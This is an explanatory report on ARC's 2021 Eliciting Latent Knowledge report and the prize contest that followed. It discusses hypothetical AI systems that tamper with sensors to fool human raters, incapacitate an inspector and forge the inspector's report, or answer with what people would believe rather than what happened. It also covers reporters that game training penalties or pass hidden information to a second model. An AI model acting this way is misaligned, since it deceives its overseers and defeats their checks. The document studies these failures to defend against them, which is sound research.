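# The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge and its reception

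## What problem did the report pose, and how did its authors work on it?

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report facts that it uses internally but does not show in its normal output. The problem becomes serious when people cannot check the answers themselves, because a model that learned from human answers may have learned only to say what people would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) coined the name in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Over about a hundred pages, they proposed a series of ways to train a model to answer honestly, and for each one they looked for a case in which it would fail.

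Paul Christiano and Mark Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. ARC was less than a year old. Christiano (2021) had announced it on 27 April in *Announcing the alignment research center*, a few months after leaving OpenAI. He and Xu were still its only researchers when it published a recruitment notice, *ARC is hiring*, after the report. They worked almost entirely with pen and paper, reasoning that one can usually see without an experiment that a proposed algorithm would fail in some plausible situation.

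### Earlier statements of the problem

The authors did not present the problem as new. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long worked on what they called ontology identification. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or a machine uses to describe the world, and the task is to find, inside an AI's model of the world, the things that human goals refer to. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website devoted partly to such questions, describes an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn matter into diamond. The agent's hypotheses about its surroundings are programs that predict the input from its webcam. One of these programs may well contain a model of the world accurate to the atom, but the designers have no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. They also cannot just reward the agent for pictures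 of diamonds, because it could then seize the webcam and feed it pictures.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had raised a similar question about human values, which he called the pointers problem. People want their friends to be happy, not just to seem happy, so their values depend on things they infer and never directly observe. The problem is to identify which features of the world, or of an AI's model of it, correspond to those things. Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as ontology identification.

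The closest forerunner is an argument in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, which the report credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. One person puts objects on a pedestal, a second presses a button when they see a strawberry there, and an AI learns from the button presses what it should produce. The second person also presses the button when a plastic strawberry fools them.

*ARC's first technical report*, the announcement that accompanied publication, presents ARC's main contribution as a large set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard. ARC also narrowed the question to models trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error, and left aside the borderline cases that had occupied much of the earlier discussion.

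### The SmartVault

The running example is a building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that the right combination of movements could stop even a very skilled thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so they build an AI to do it. The AI works in three steps.

1. A *predictor* takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions.
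2. People watch forecast videos and rate them, and a further model learns to predict their ratings.
3. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast video rates best.

People can rate a plan's predicted video without understanding the plan, so the search can use plans too intricate for anyone to follow. But they are rating only what the video shows. Suppose one plan keeps the thief out, while another lets the thief leave with the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Both predicted videos show a diamond on its pedestal, so both plans get top ratings. If the second plan's video looks slightly better, the search will choose that plan. This is *sensor tampering*, meaning any action that makes the observations look good whatever is really happening.

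An obvious remedy is to install more cameras, perhaps pointed at one another, and to have people watch them more carefully. Christiano and colleagues think this is prudent but will not rely on it, because a better planner may fool all the sensors. They also dislike that the owner must keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. Sending someone into the vault to look does not help in principle, because an inspector is one more sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report itself. If systems that choose plans nobody understands work well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one, even if others decline to.

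### Two reporters

The problem looks solvable because the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. It could hardly forecast what the camera will show once the picture is in place without taking the picture into account. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still in the room, and get an answer drawn from what the predictor represents, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't know how the trick worked.

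The authors therefore add a second output, which they call the *reporter*, to the predictor. Both outputs share the computation that works out what is going on. The first turns the result into video, and the reporter uses it to answer questions in ordinary language.

Training the reporter is hard because people can't reliably answer questions about plans they can't follow. The *baseline strategy* is to train it only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI runs the vault, any viewer can spot its clumsy attempts at tampering, and people label what happened. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering honestly when the plans become harder to follow. This is plausible because the predictor has already inferred the situation, and putting its results into words might be the most natural way for the reporter to get the training questions right.

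To see how the strategy could fail, the authors suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a *Bayes net*, a graph in which each node is a variable and the arrows show which variables depend directly on which, with probabilities attached. The predictor's net has nodes for the first part of the video, the actions, the second part of the video and many other things, such as the voltage on a wire and the contents of the room. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions at their known values, computes a joint probability distribution over all the other nodes, and uses it to forecast the second part. The human's net has different nodes. When labelling an example, the human sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the likely values of the nodes in the human net, and uses the relevant ones to answer the question.

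The authors want the reporter to be the *direct translator*, which converts the values the predictor has inferred into values for the human nodes. In their example, the human has a single node for the diamond's whereabouts, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point (x, y, z) that records what is there. The conversion is a short loop that goes through the points, finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers that point, and sets the human node accordingly. When the camera is filming a picture, the predictor still places the diamond in the robber's pack, so the direct translator answers that it is gone.

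The *human simulator* uses almost nothing that the predictor has inferred. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the forecast of the second part, and runs the human's inference on them. A person who saw a diamond on the pedestal and didn't understand the actions would conclude that the diamond was safe, so the human simulator answers that it is.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that the human simulator need not be trying to please people, though its name may suggest this. It works out the answers for itself, much as a person would, whereas the direct translator looks them up in the predictor. Even with honest aims, the human simulator would miss a trick that people cannot see, because human-level reasoning from the video will not reveal it.

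The authors do not expect a large neural network to reason as tidily as a Bayes net. They defend the simplification by arguing that networks plausibly reason in a similar way some of the time, and that it would be odd for a good training method to fail merely because the predictor was simple. They suspect that a messier predictor would make an honest reporter harder to train.

### Labelling errors

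The two reporters give the same answers on the training set. The weak AI does nothing there that people cannot follow, so a person's beliefs about what happened would be correct. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an Astral Codex Ten post for general readers, concludes that if the labels contain no mistakes, nothing in them favours the truth over what the questioner believes, and the model might as well choose between them at random.

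Labelling mistakes make matters worse, as some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and each reporter gives 99% probability to the answer it favours. A common measure of error, or *loss*, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to the labelled answer. When a reporter agrees with the label, its loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so over 10,000 correct labels each reporter's loss totals about 100.5. Now suppose one example contains a fake that fools the labeller, who records that the diamond is present when it is gone. The direct translator gave that answer a probability of only 1%, so its loss on that example is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The human simulator makes the same mistake as the labeller, so its loss is still about 0.01.

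| Training labels | Total loss, direct translator | Total loss, human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 correct | 100.5 | 100.5 |
| 9,999 correct, 1 mistaken | 105.1 | 100.5 |

Since training reduces the loss, a single error in 10,000 turns the tie into a preference for the wrong reporter, other things being equal.

Yudkowsky treated this difficulty as central. In the Arbital article, the person with the button slips on a banana peel and presses it while a scarf is on the pedestal. A theory of whatever makes the button go down accounts for every press, including this one, which no theory of strawberries can explain. The article argues that, for a sufficiently intelligent learner, the best classifier of the labels will always involve the person who supplies them.

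Christiano and colleagues nevertheless set labelling errors aside. The baseline strategy can yield the human simulator even from perfect labels, so better labels alone would not solve the problem. Any training method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate some errors. In the table, the gap is about 4.6, so a *regulariser* (a penalty added during training to favour one kind of model among those that fit the data equally well) would outweigh the error if it penalised the human simulator by at least 4.7 more than the direct translator. Three such errors would far outweigh that penalty. Nobody can say how clean the labels must be until someone has a method that favours the direct translator at all.

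The authors also suggest several ways to clean the training data. One could penalise an answer only where a person is sure that some alternative is better, or train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be mistaken, so that the labeller abstains when in doubt. One could also look for the few examples with an outsized influence on the reporter, and relabel or discard them. The authors guess that, with enough care, even an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable. Whether or not they are right, it makes sense to work on clean data first, because a method that cannot pick out the direct translator there is unlikely to do so from data with errors.

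### The builder and the breaker

The argument so far has followed the authors' general method, which they describe as a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*. Each round has five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training only on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which it might fail: the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets.
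3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, here the human simulator.
5. The builder may reply that the case is implausible, and may press the breaker for details in the hope of exposing an inconsistency.

If the builder's reply succeeds, the breaker must find another case; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy. The authors hope to end with either a strategy that works on paper and is ready for experiments, or a case that no strategy they can think of can handle and that undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible.

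The authors judge each strategy by its *worst case*. It must work however the trained model works internally, and one conceivable failure rules it out, however improbable. They chose this standard mainly because they fear that methods that work on weaker systems could break down quickly once AI surpasses people. The breaker's counterexample must be logically consistent and physically possible. The authors also set aside bizarre reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it outputs "banana", because they expect ordinary regularisation to deal with those.

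The builder's solution must also be what Alignment Research Center staff call competitive. The model with the reporter must take about as much computation to train as the model without it, run in similar time, and do its original job about as well. Without this condition, the builder could win easily, for instance by proposing a predictor too weak to find a plan that people cannot follow.

Most rounds stay informal. The authors compare this to a mathematician who outlines a proof and believes the details could be filled in, and they treat a failure to supply those details on request as a warning. In one appendix they supply the details for a world that runs on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor represents every cell. The people see only the number of living cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain those counts using a short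 list of objects that sit still, flicker or drift. In such a world, one can write both reporters as short programs.

### Narrow elicitation and knowledge

A *counterexample* in the report is a case in which the reporter gives a clearly bad answer even though the model knows better. The breaker has to show three things.

The model must understand the question. Being able to predict what people would say about practically any hypothetical case is enough, since that determines what they mean by "diamond" and "in the room".

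The answer must also be unambiguously wrong. The breaker may use a story in which a thief steals the diamond and leaves a fake, but not one in which somebody replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, because in that case the answer would not be clearly wrong.

Finally, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while answering that the event didn't happen. With the human simulator, this happens when the predictor forecasts a convincing image of a diamond because a fake will be there, but the reporter answers that the real diamond never moved.

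The authors require errors to be unambiguous, so they restrict the project to *narrow elicitation*, which covers questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what had happened. The model need not teach people new concepts. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven because tiny machines in his brain tipped the balance. The authors would accept "chance" as the explanation, since people ordinarily have no better account of such choices. But suppose Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris" after a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers it. People ordinarily explain that answer by saying he learned it at school, and here that explanation is plainly false.

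Christiano and colleagues think narrow elicitation may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If an AI can keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can postpone the hard questions about what they want. They also argue that if it is ever debatable whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. The weak point is manipulation, because someone could change a person's values by means the person would never recognise, and narrow questions would not reveal it. Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest comparing many futures that look equally good in advance and distrusting conclusions that the person reaches in only a few of them, but they concede that this needs much more work.

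The authors have no formal definition of *knowledge* and do not expect one before somebody solves the problem, so they offer informal signs of it. In the vault example, some feature of the predictor's computation should vary reliably with whether the diamond is there, and the predictor should forecast better because of it. On the plan in question, that same feature should make the forecast fit what really happens much better than it would fit a world in which the reporter's answer was true. The authors do not know how to test for these signs in an arbitrary network, so they rely on human judgment. That is good enough for the human simulator, which would give the wrong answer however well the predictor represented the theft. In harder cases, people may disagree about whether a model really knew, but the authors would regard a strategy that left only such cases unresolved as significant progress.

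## Which training strategies did the report try, and how did each fail?

The baseline strategy fails because the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to every question that a person can label correctly. The builder can either find labelled examples on which the two reporters differ, or keep the same data and penalise some structural feature of the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues tried three ways of improving the data and five penalties. They described a counterexample to each, though they were much less confident in some counterexamples than in others.

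### Better training data

The most useful training examples would fool an onlooker but not the person labeling them. Someone could produce these by running the vault by hand, trying to deceive the people watching, and then labeling the results. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of after some searching. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a trick around flaw 9. An equally able onlooker thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that gives the onlooker's answer gets the example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right if the predictor has detected the trick.

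The breaker answers with a better human simulator. The operator and the onlooker understand the world through the same concepts, and the operator only knew where to look. A reporter could therefore check all hundred flaws, or more generally do the best inference it can with human concepts. It would still miss some tricks, but only those that the predictor also misses, and the direct translator fails on those too, so the two reporters again perform equally well on the training data. They differ once the AI exploits something that no human concept covers, such as a property of transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless. Only the direct translator reports that tampering.

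People could then learn about transistors. The report uses "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people extend their understanding, from reading books to running experiments, and imagines AI assistants speeding this up. Several proposals for training such assistants, including debate between AI systems, depend on dividing a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Nobody knows whether these proposals would work, but the report lets the builder assume that they would, and that the assistants would honestly report what they find. A person with this help could run the vault using tricks that the old human concepts cannot explain, and label them correctly.

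Gradient descent improves the predictor's forecasts whether or not anyone can understand the result. People and their assistants must reach the same knowledge by steps they understand, and there is no reason to expect the two routes to need similar amounts of computation. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, might take far less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Since a solution to ELK is allowed only slightly more resources than training the AI without a reporter, people could run out of resources before their science caught up. The bad reporter would then reason as well as it could with the best concepts people had been able to reach. The builder could still win this round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, using similar resources, but ARC did not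 see how to show this.

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, people could use a similar search to choose their model of the world. This is the idea behind *imitative generalisation*. The strategy is to train a model to predict what a person with AI assistants would forecast after adopting each possible change to the human Bayes net, then search for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes the person finds improbable. The person adopts that change, uses the updated net to run the vault, and labels what happens. A reporter limited to concepts that science could reach will now get some of the labels wrong.

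The plan works if the new model of the world adds to the old one, for instance by explaining transistors while "diamond" and "robber" keep their usual meanings. But the model that forecasts best may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers, or it may keep those names and change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices. This difference between the concepts the AI uses to model the world and those people use is called *ontology mismatch*. Someone who adopted such a model could predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

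### Ontology identification

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* left open whether the builder had lost, because people can study the predictor's model even if they could never have discovered it themselves. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code. Working out its rules unaided might have taken people tens of thousands of years, but with the program running in front of them, they might find themselves in it within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it.

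That is a hope, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a procedure by which people would recognise the right match in any model, however strange, even if it took too long to run in practice. Without one, people still have a model that forecasts well, and their search for a reporter may still return the human simulator, which now uses the best concepts people can understand.

The report calls this part of the problem *ontology identification*, after an older MIRI problem, and uses the term only for predictors that do inference in some probabilistic model. In the standard example, an AI thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects, but the report considers such a clean mismatch unlikely and probably among the easier ones. An AI might also think at a higher level than people do, and forecast the long run from laws of social behaviour that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. The report's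 main concern is mismatches too messy to fit either description. Large language models already contained some structures people could recognise and many they could not.

ARC was unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. It suspected that much of the rest lay with predictors that run their own learning or search process, where more hidden knowledge could form.

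### Complexity and computation time

If no set of labels is guaranteed to distinguish the two reporters, the builder needs a regulariser, which adds a penalty to the training loss. Both reporters have the same error on clean data, so training favours the one with the lower penalty.

The natural first strategy is to penalise complex reporters. The human simulator must contain the whole human model of the world and a method of reasoning with it, whereas the direct translator need only specify how the predictor represents each human concept. Training a separate reporter for a single kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, ought to increase this difference in complexity, because the translator would then need only a few concepts while the simulator would still need the entire model.

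The breaker makes the predictor bigger. The translator may then have to grow, but the simulator's complexity stays the same because it depends only on the human net. Suppose the simulator takes a million parameters, and the translator takes one parameter for every 1,000 nodes in the predictor's net, or one for every 100,000 if it answers only one kind of question.

| Nodes in the predictor | Human simulator | Direct translator, all questions | Direct translator, one kind of question |
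|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 100 billion | 1 million | 100 million | 1 million |
| 10 trillion | 1 million | 10 billion | 100 million |

With these figures, the penalty selects the translator below a billion nodes and the simulator above that. Asking only one kind of question raises the crossing point to 100 billion nodes but does not remove it. The growth could come from extra layers between the AI's concepts and ours. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy if the predictor tracks solid bodies, but requires longer and longer functions if it tracks molecules, atoms or fields. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes that physics cannot supply such layers indefinitely, but expects other kinds of mismatch to have a similar effect.

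A penalty on computation time looks more promising. To answer a question, the simulator must do inference in the human net, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. That lookup could itself be slow in a predictor with ten trillion nodes. But the simulator may also get slower, since it must do the best inference it can to match labels from well-informed operators. The time the translator saves by reusing the predictor's inference may grow with the size of the predictor.

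Whether the simulator's computation grows enough depends on the training questions. If they require only modest inference in the human net, the simulator's computation levels off, and translation again takes more once the predictor is large enough. Hard questions are easy to invent, but many, such as those about the contents of an encrypted message, are equally hard for both reporters and so favour neither. The builder needs questions that are laborious to answer from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's conclusions, and translation must also save more time than any other shortcut. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone could construct such a data set, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They would even have welcomed a reporter that used translation only some of the time, alongside other tricks, because training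 would still have had to discover how to translate, and people might be able to extract that part.

### Late variables and early answers

Another way to penalize computation depends on which of the predictor's variables the reporter uses. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last (furthest "downstream"), while the translator can read variables computed earlier. So the trainer lets the reporter read any variable but penalizes it for all the computation that produced the values it reads. The trainer also penalizes the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading the raw inputs and recomputing everything itself.

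For example, a thief might take the diamond from behind a fake screen that rips later in the video. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has modeled the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has also predicted whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a viewer will believe.

The counterexample is a reporter that learns to stop early. When the predictor is huge, each further step takes so much computation that it helps to look for any argument that already settles the answer. An honest reporter would stop once it had an argument that the diamond was in the room. A reporter can finish sooner if it also accepts an argument that the viewer will *believe* the diamond is in the room. This shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy in training, because the viewers there are right.

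A robber might first rig the camera so that it always shows a diamond, and only then decide whether to steal the real one. Once the camera is rigged, the viewer will believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. The reporter stops at that point and answers that the diamond is safe.

### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor, as a dictionary is to one language. It might report a diamond whenever the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, and if those nodes stood for something else, its answers would be meaningless. The human simulator reads only the nodes for the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. This difference suggests penalising a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

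Nobody can count those predictors directly, so the report's algorithm searches for the simplest alternative predictor that gives plausible answers when joined to the reporter, and subtracts that alternative's complexity from the reporter's penalty. A reporter that works with almost any predictor gets a small discount, while one that works only with the actual predictor gets a discount equal to that predictor's full complexity.

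A bad reporter can get the full discount by memorising the predictor. Before each answer, it checks a random detail of the predictor against its memorised description, outputs nonsense if the two don't match, and otherwise simulates a human. Suppose the description takes 500,000 parameters, the simulator takes a million as before, and the translator takes ten million. The memorising simulator then needs 1.5 million parameters and gets at least as large a discount as the translator, so it wins. The translator could win only if the predictor's description took more than nine million parameters, which is the difference in size between the translator and the original simulator.

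For this to work, the predictor must be short to describe but large enough to make translation long. The Game of Life world, where the predictor tracks cells and people infer objects from block counts, is a precise example. One kind of object has five cells and moves diagonally, and another has thirteen and moves in a straight line across the grid. When objects collide, they turn into an "active" clump that produces new objects at known rates.

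The predictor keeps a probability distribution over possible histories of the whole grid and discards those that conflict with the counts. The translator finds the probability that an object is at a certain place and time by adding up the probabilities of the histories in which the matching pattern of cells appears there. The simulator takes the counts from each history and works out which objects a person would infer from them.

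Three rules govern every cell, so the laws of this world stay short however large the grid is. The translator has to store each pattern cell by cell and compare every cell to find a match, so an object of five million cells takes a million times as much storage and checking as one of five. The human account of how the object moves and where it comes from grows more slowly, and so does the work of reasoning about it if people's observations become coarser as objects get larger. With large enough objects, the translator is both more complex and slower than reasoning from the human account, and a predictor with a short description is easy to memorise.

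A real predictor would also need a distribution over starting conditions. If its world contains people, that distribution has to include human psychology, which has no short description, so memorising the predictor would add more complexity. ARC doubted that this rescues the penalty, though it did not consider the matter completely settled. Either reporter already determines how people answer questions, so both get the discount for that part of the predictor, and the translator must make up for its extra complexity in the rest.

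### Consistency across inputs

The human simulator gives whatever answer looks best for each input separately. Someone who compared its answers across many inputs might find that it reported tampering in one world but not in a nearly identical one, because a viewer could see the tampering only in the first.

Correlations can also reveal it. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them, and a group of plans share the odd feature of repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera's software, so it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber. A person sees nothing special in the feature and assigns 1% to each.

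The diamond looks safe in about half of the forecast videos. For each of these, the simulator gives the answer a person would, that tampering and a working vault are equally likely and almost certainly didn't both happen. Across all the videos, it therefore assigns a 25% chance to tampering and a 25% chance to the diamond being safe, but hardly ever both. Independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator assigns 49% to tampering and 1% to the diamond being safe, and the two coincide about as often as chance would predict. The simulator's strong negative correlation comes from explaining the video after the fact, so the trainer can penalise it.

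A bad reporter must now give answers that agree across exponentially many inputs it has not seen, so answering truthfully might become the easiest way to stay consistent. Similarly, in complexity theory, a weak verifier can check far more by questioning two powerful provers that cannot communicate with each other than by questioning one.

The breaker describes a reporter that starts from the simulator's answers, looks for correlations that would raise suspicion, and shifts its answers to offset them without changing what it says about the video. Such a reporter might look more consistent than the honest translator, because the human model contains errors that the translator will not reproduce. Most of this work depends only on the human model, but finding that model's errors seems to require running the enormous predictor many times. The reporter might instead manage with a model only twice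 the size of the human one. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, this would take very little computation by comparison.

The authors called this argument "very far from watertight". They suspected that some way to cheat always exists, since several consistent stories can fit the same facts and something like a preference for simple explanations has to choose among them. But they had not proved that cheating always takes little computation, and they thought some consistency check might well give the translator a large computational advantage. Consistency checks could also supply the hard questions that the time penalty lacked, so the two penalties work better together. Entrants to the prize contest later built on this approach.

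### How complex can translation be?

Most of the counterexamples to the penalties depend on translation becoming hard to compute. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, objected that the problem is intractable if the correct translation can be arbitrarily hard to compute, so anyone hoping to solve it would have to show that this difficulty has some upper limit. Christiano replied that the translator can grow without limit as the predictor grows, but he did not think it could be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. Learning the two together might then not be much harder than learning the predictor alone.

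His reason was that a predictor knows only what it uses to reduce its error. On that definition, there is some hope that the translator needs to be no more complex than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the human model. But the predictor need not know facts that make no difference to its forecast, which may include what happens in a room already hidden by a perfect screen.

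The illustrative figures for the complexity penalty fit Christiano's reply, because they always give the translator a thousandth as many parameters as the predictor has nodes. The Game of Life example is harder to reconcile with the reply, since a translator that stores huge patterns can be far longer than the description of the predictor. To stay short, the translator would have to reconstruct the patterns when needed. Christiano and colleagues sketch something similar for an AI that reasons about quarks. The reporter would store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and search for a function of the predictor's variables that fits them. This makes the reporter shorter but requires more computation, and the search would still return the human simulator unless the builder found another way to exclude it.

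## What did readers and the prize contest add?

Readers began proposing their own strategies in December 2021, in comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Scott Viteri suggested working backwards from the predictor's forecasts to the hidden states of the world that could have produced them. Christiano replied that it wasn't clear how to do this, and David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, then offered a method.

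### Comparing states by their predictions

davidad's method uses two models, the human's and the machine's. Each model has a state, which is its current picture of the world. Given an action, it predicts the next observation and moves to a new state. The two kinds of state may have nothing in common internally, but both models predict the same camera and respond to the same actions. One can therefore measure how far a human state *h* is from a machine state *m* by how differently the two models predict from there.

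An imaginary adversary does the measuring. It feeds the same action to both models and scores the difference *D* between their predictions. Both models then move to their next states and the adversary chooses again, with later scores counting for less. The distance is the highest total score the adversary can expect:

d(h, m) = max over actions a of [ D(h, m, a) + γ · E d(h′, m′) ]

Here h′ and m′ are the next states, E is the average over how things might turn out, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is ½, a disagreement of 1 on the first step adds 1 to the total, while the same disagreement on the fourth step adds ⅛. davidad had also considered a distance that puts two states as far apart as possible if any course of action eventually makes the predictions diverge completely. He rejected it as too strict, because a machine that knows more than people will nearly always diverge from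 them somewhere.

People can judge how good each human state is. davidad would value a machine state by averaging the values of the human states near it, giving the nearest ones the most weight. A machine state far from every human state would get a warning or a penalty.

Christiano answered by describing a form of sensor tampering. The AI connects the camera and the actuators to a box that simulates the human's model of the world, starting from a state in which all is well. The box receives each action and shows the camera what the human's model predicts. No action the adversary picks will make the two predictions differ, so the distance is zero and the tampered state gets the same value as the good one.

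davidad had several replies. If the machine's predictions match those of the human model forever, he argued, then at that point the machine has no knowledge of the difference for anyone to elicit. Christiano placed the knowledge earlier, since the machine had to reason about the tampering to predict that it would work. davidad also pointed out that something outside the box might break it and reveal the truth, and a good machine model would allow for that.

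His main argument was that a planner that avoids distant states would never reach the finished box. While the AI is still building the box, a few different actions would make the box show bizarre images that no human model would expect. The adversary would find those actions, and the distance would grow as the box neared completion, because it would take fewer steps to produce such images.

Christiano doubted that half-built boxes would stand out in this way, because a capable AI might be able to tamper with the sensors from many ordinary states too. The AI could also commit itself in advance by installing a device that blocks any action sequence without the right cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to match with a different sequence. The adversary then couldn't change a few late steps to expose the box. davidad had expected such a reply and suspected that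 these commitments could always be undone, but Christiano was less convinced. He agreed, though, that tampering that never leaves any sign is unrealistic, and that more realistic kinds should be much easier to catch.

### Extra sensors and new experiments

Christiano answered this and several other proposals, including ones from Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell, in the Alignment Research Center's follow-up post, *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One proposal was to install extra sensors that the predictor never has to forecast and show their readings to the people who label the training data. Christiano worried that the reporter would guess those readings too, and answer as a person who had seen them all would. Its guesses would not need to be perfect, and they might take little extra computation if the AI could notice the sensors or work out where people would put them.

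Another proposal was to train a model to forecast the reading of any described sensor, real or hypothetical. But all the training examples come from real sensors. If the model can detect that a described sensor was never built, it might treat the description as a sign of an anomaly in the data and base its forecast on that. Even if it did forecast what the sensor would have shown, the correct answer might be a false reading, because an AI that seeks out sensors to tamper with would have tampered with that one too.

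People could instead ask a second AI to design an experiment that exposes any tampering. But the experiment might itself tamper with an untouched vault and produce alarming evidence. One remedy is to be suspicious only if a short experiment reveals a problem, because undoing existing tampering should take less time than starting afresh. In Christiano's illustrative figures, tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps can be undone in N. Tampering that took 200 steps can then be undone in 10, which correctly raises suspicion. But tampering that took 2,100 steps takes 200 to undo, whereas fresh tampering can take little more than 100, so the heavily tampered vault would look safer than an untouched one.

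Christiano claimed only that these failures were possible. He accepted that the hopes behind the proposals might hold in practice, and he did not estimate how likely the failures were.

### The contest

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy submitted before 15 February. A strategy could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it survived every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need to assume something new to defeat it. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or needed a new idea to break.

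ARC's list of counterexamples combined those in the report with newer ones, such as tampering that no later action could reveal. ARC could add to the list during the contest, and later entries had to address the additions. ARC also paid for four earlier proposals, giving davidad $5,000, Kumar $3,000, Maxwell $2,000 and Yonadav Shavit $1,000. It included the counterexamples to these proposals in the list.

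An entrant's post, *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, describes the contest as mostly a way for ARC to find researchers it might hire. ARC itself said a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and it encouraged them to ask "dumb" questions.

The first round covered entries submitted before 14 January. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, although the list names Jacob Hilton twice. Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

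The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC grouped about 90% of the entries by the counterexamples that defeated them.

### Rewarding informative answers

Since the human simulator gives the same answer in any two worlds that produce the same video, some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

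A bad reporter can earn this reward by answering at random. Suppose a person who watched the video would think there was a 1% chance of theft. The reporter could answer "stolen" for 1% of such videos, using arbitrary details of the predictor's state to choose which. Its answers would vary from world to world but would not reflect what happened. This takes little more work than ordinary human simulation, and ARC considered the counterexample already listed. The best entries of this kind therefore received only honourable mentions.

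Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for helping a second AI with a task, because random answers would be of little use. The task was usually to guess the predictor's internal activations, though some entrants suggested forecasting later observations or defending the sensors. A second AI with limited computing power may be unable to use random answers, whereas honest ones summarise the situation in a simple form.

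The reporter could still do well by using its answers to pass hidden information to the second AI instead of telling the truth. ARC thought the simplest versions of this strategy were nearly always possible, and gave an honourable mention to entries with no defence against them. Many entries restricted the form of the answers and checked whether the answers agreed with one another. To defeat those entries, ARC had to assume that a false but consistent account of the world could carry the hidden information efficiently, and it was not sure this was possible in general. It considered this a substantial new pessimistic assumption, so it awarded those entries prizes. Sixteen of the listed winners, counting each team as one, belong to this family, more than to all the other families combined.

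### Requiring continuity

Marks is the only winner listed for requiring continuity. Suppose a robber steals the diamond while raising a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each later attempt as on the one before. On the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the camera's video. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts, then abruptly answers that it is safe on the tenth. The direct translator should not change its answer, because almost nothing about the theft has changed.

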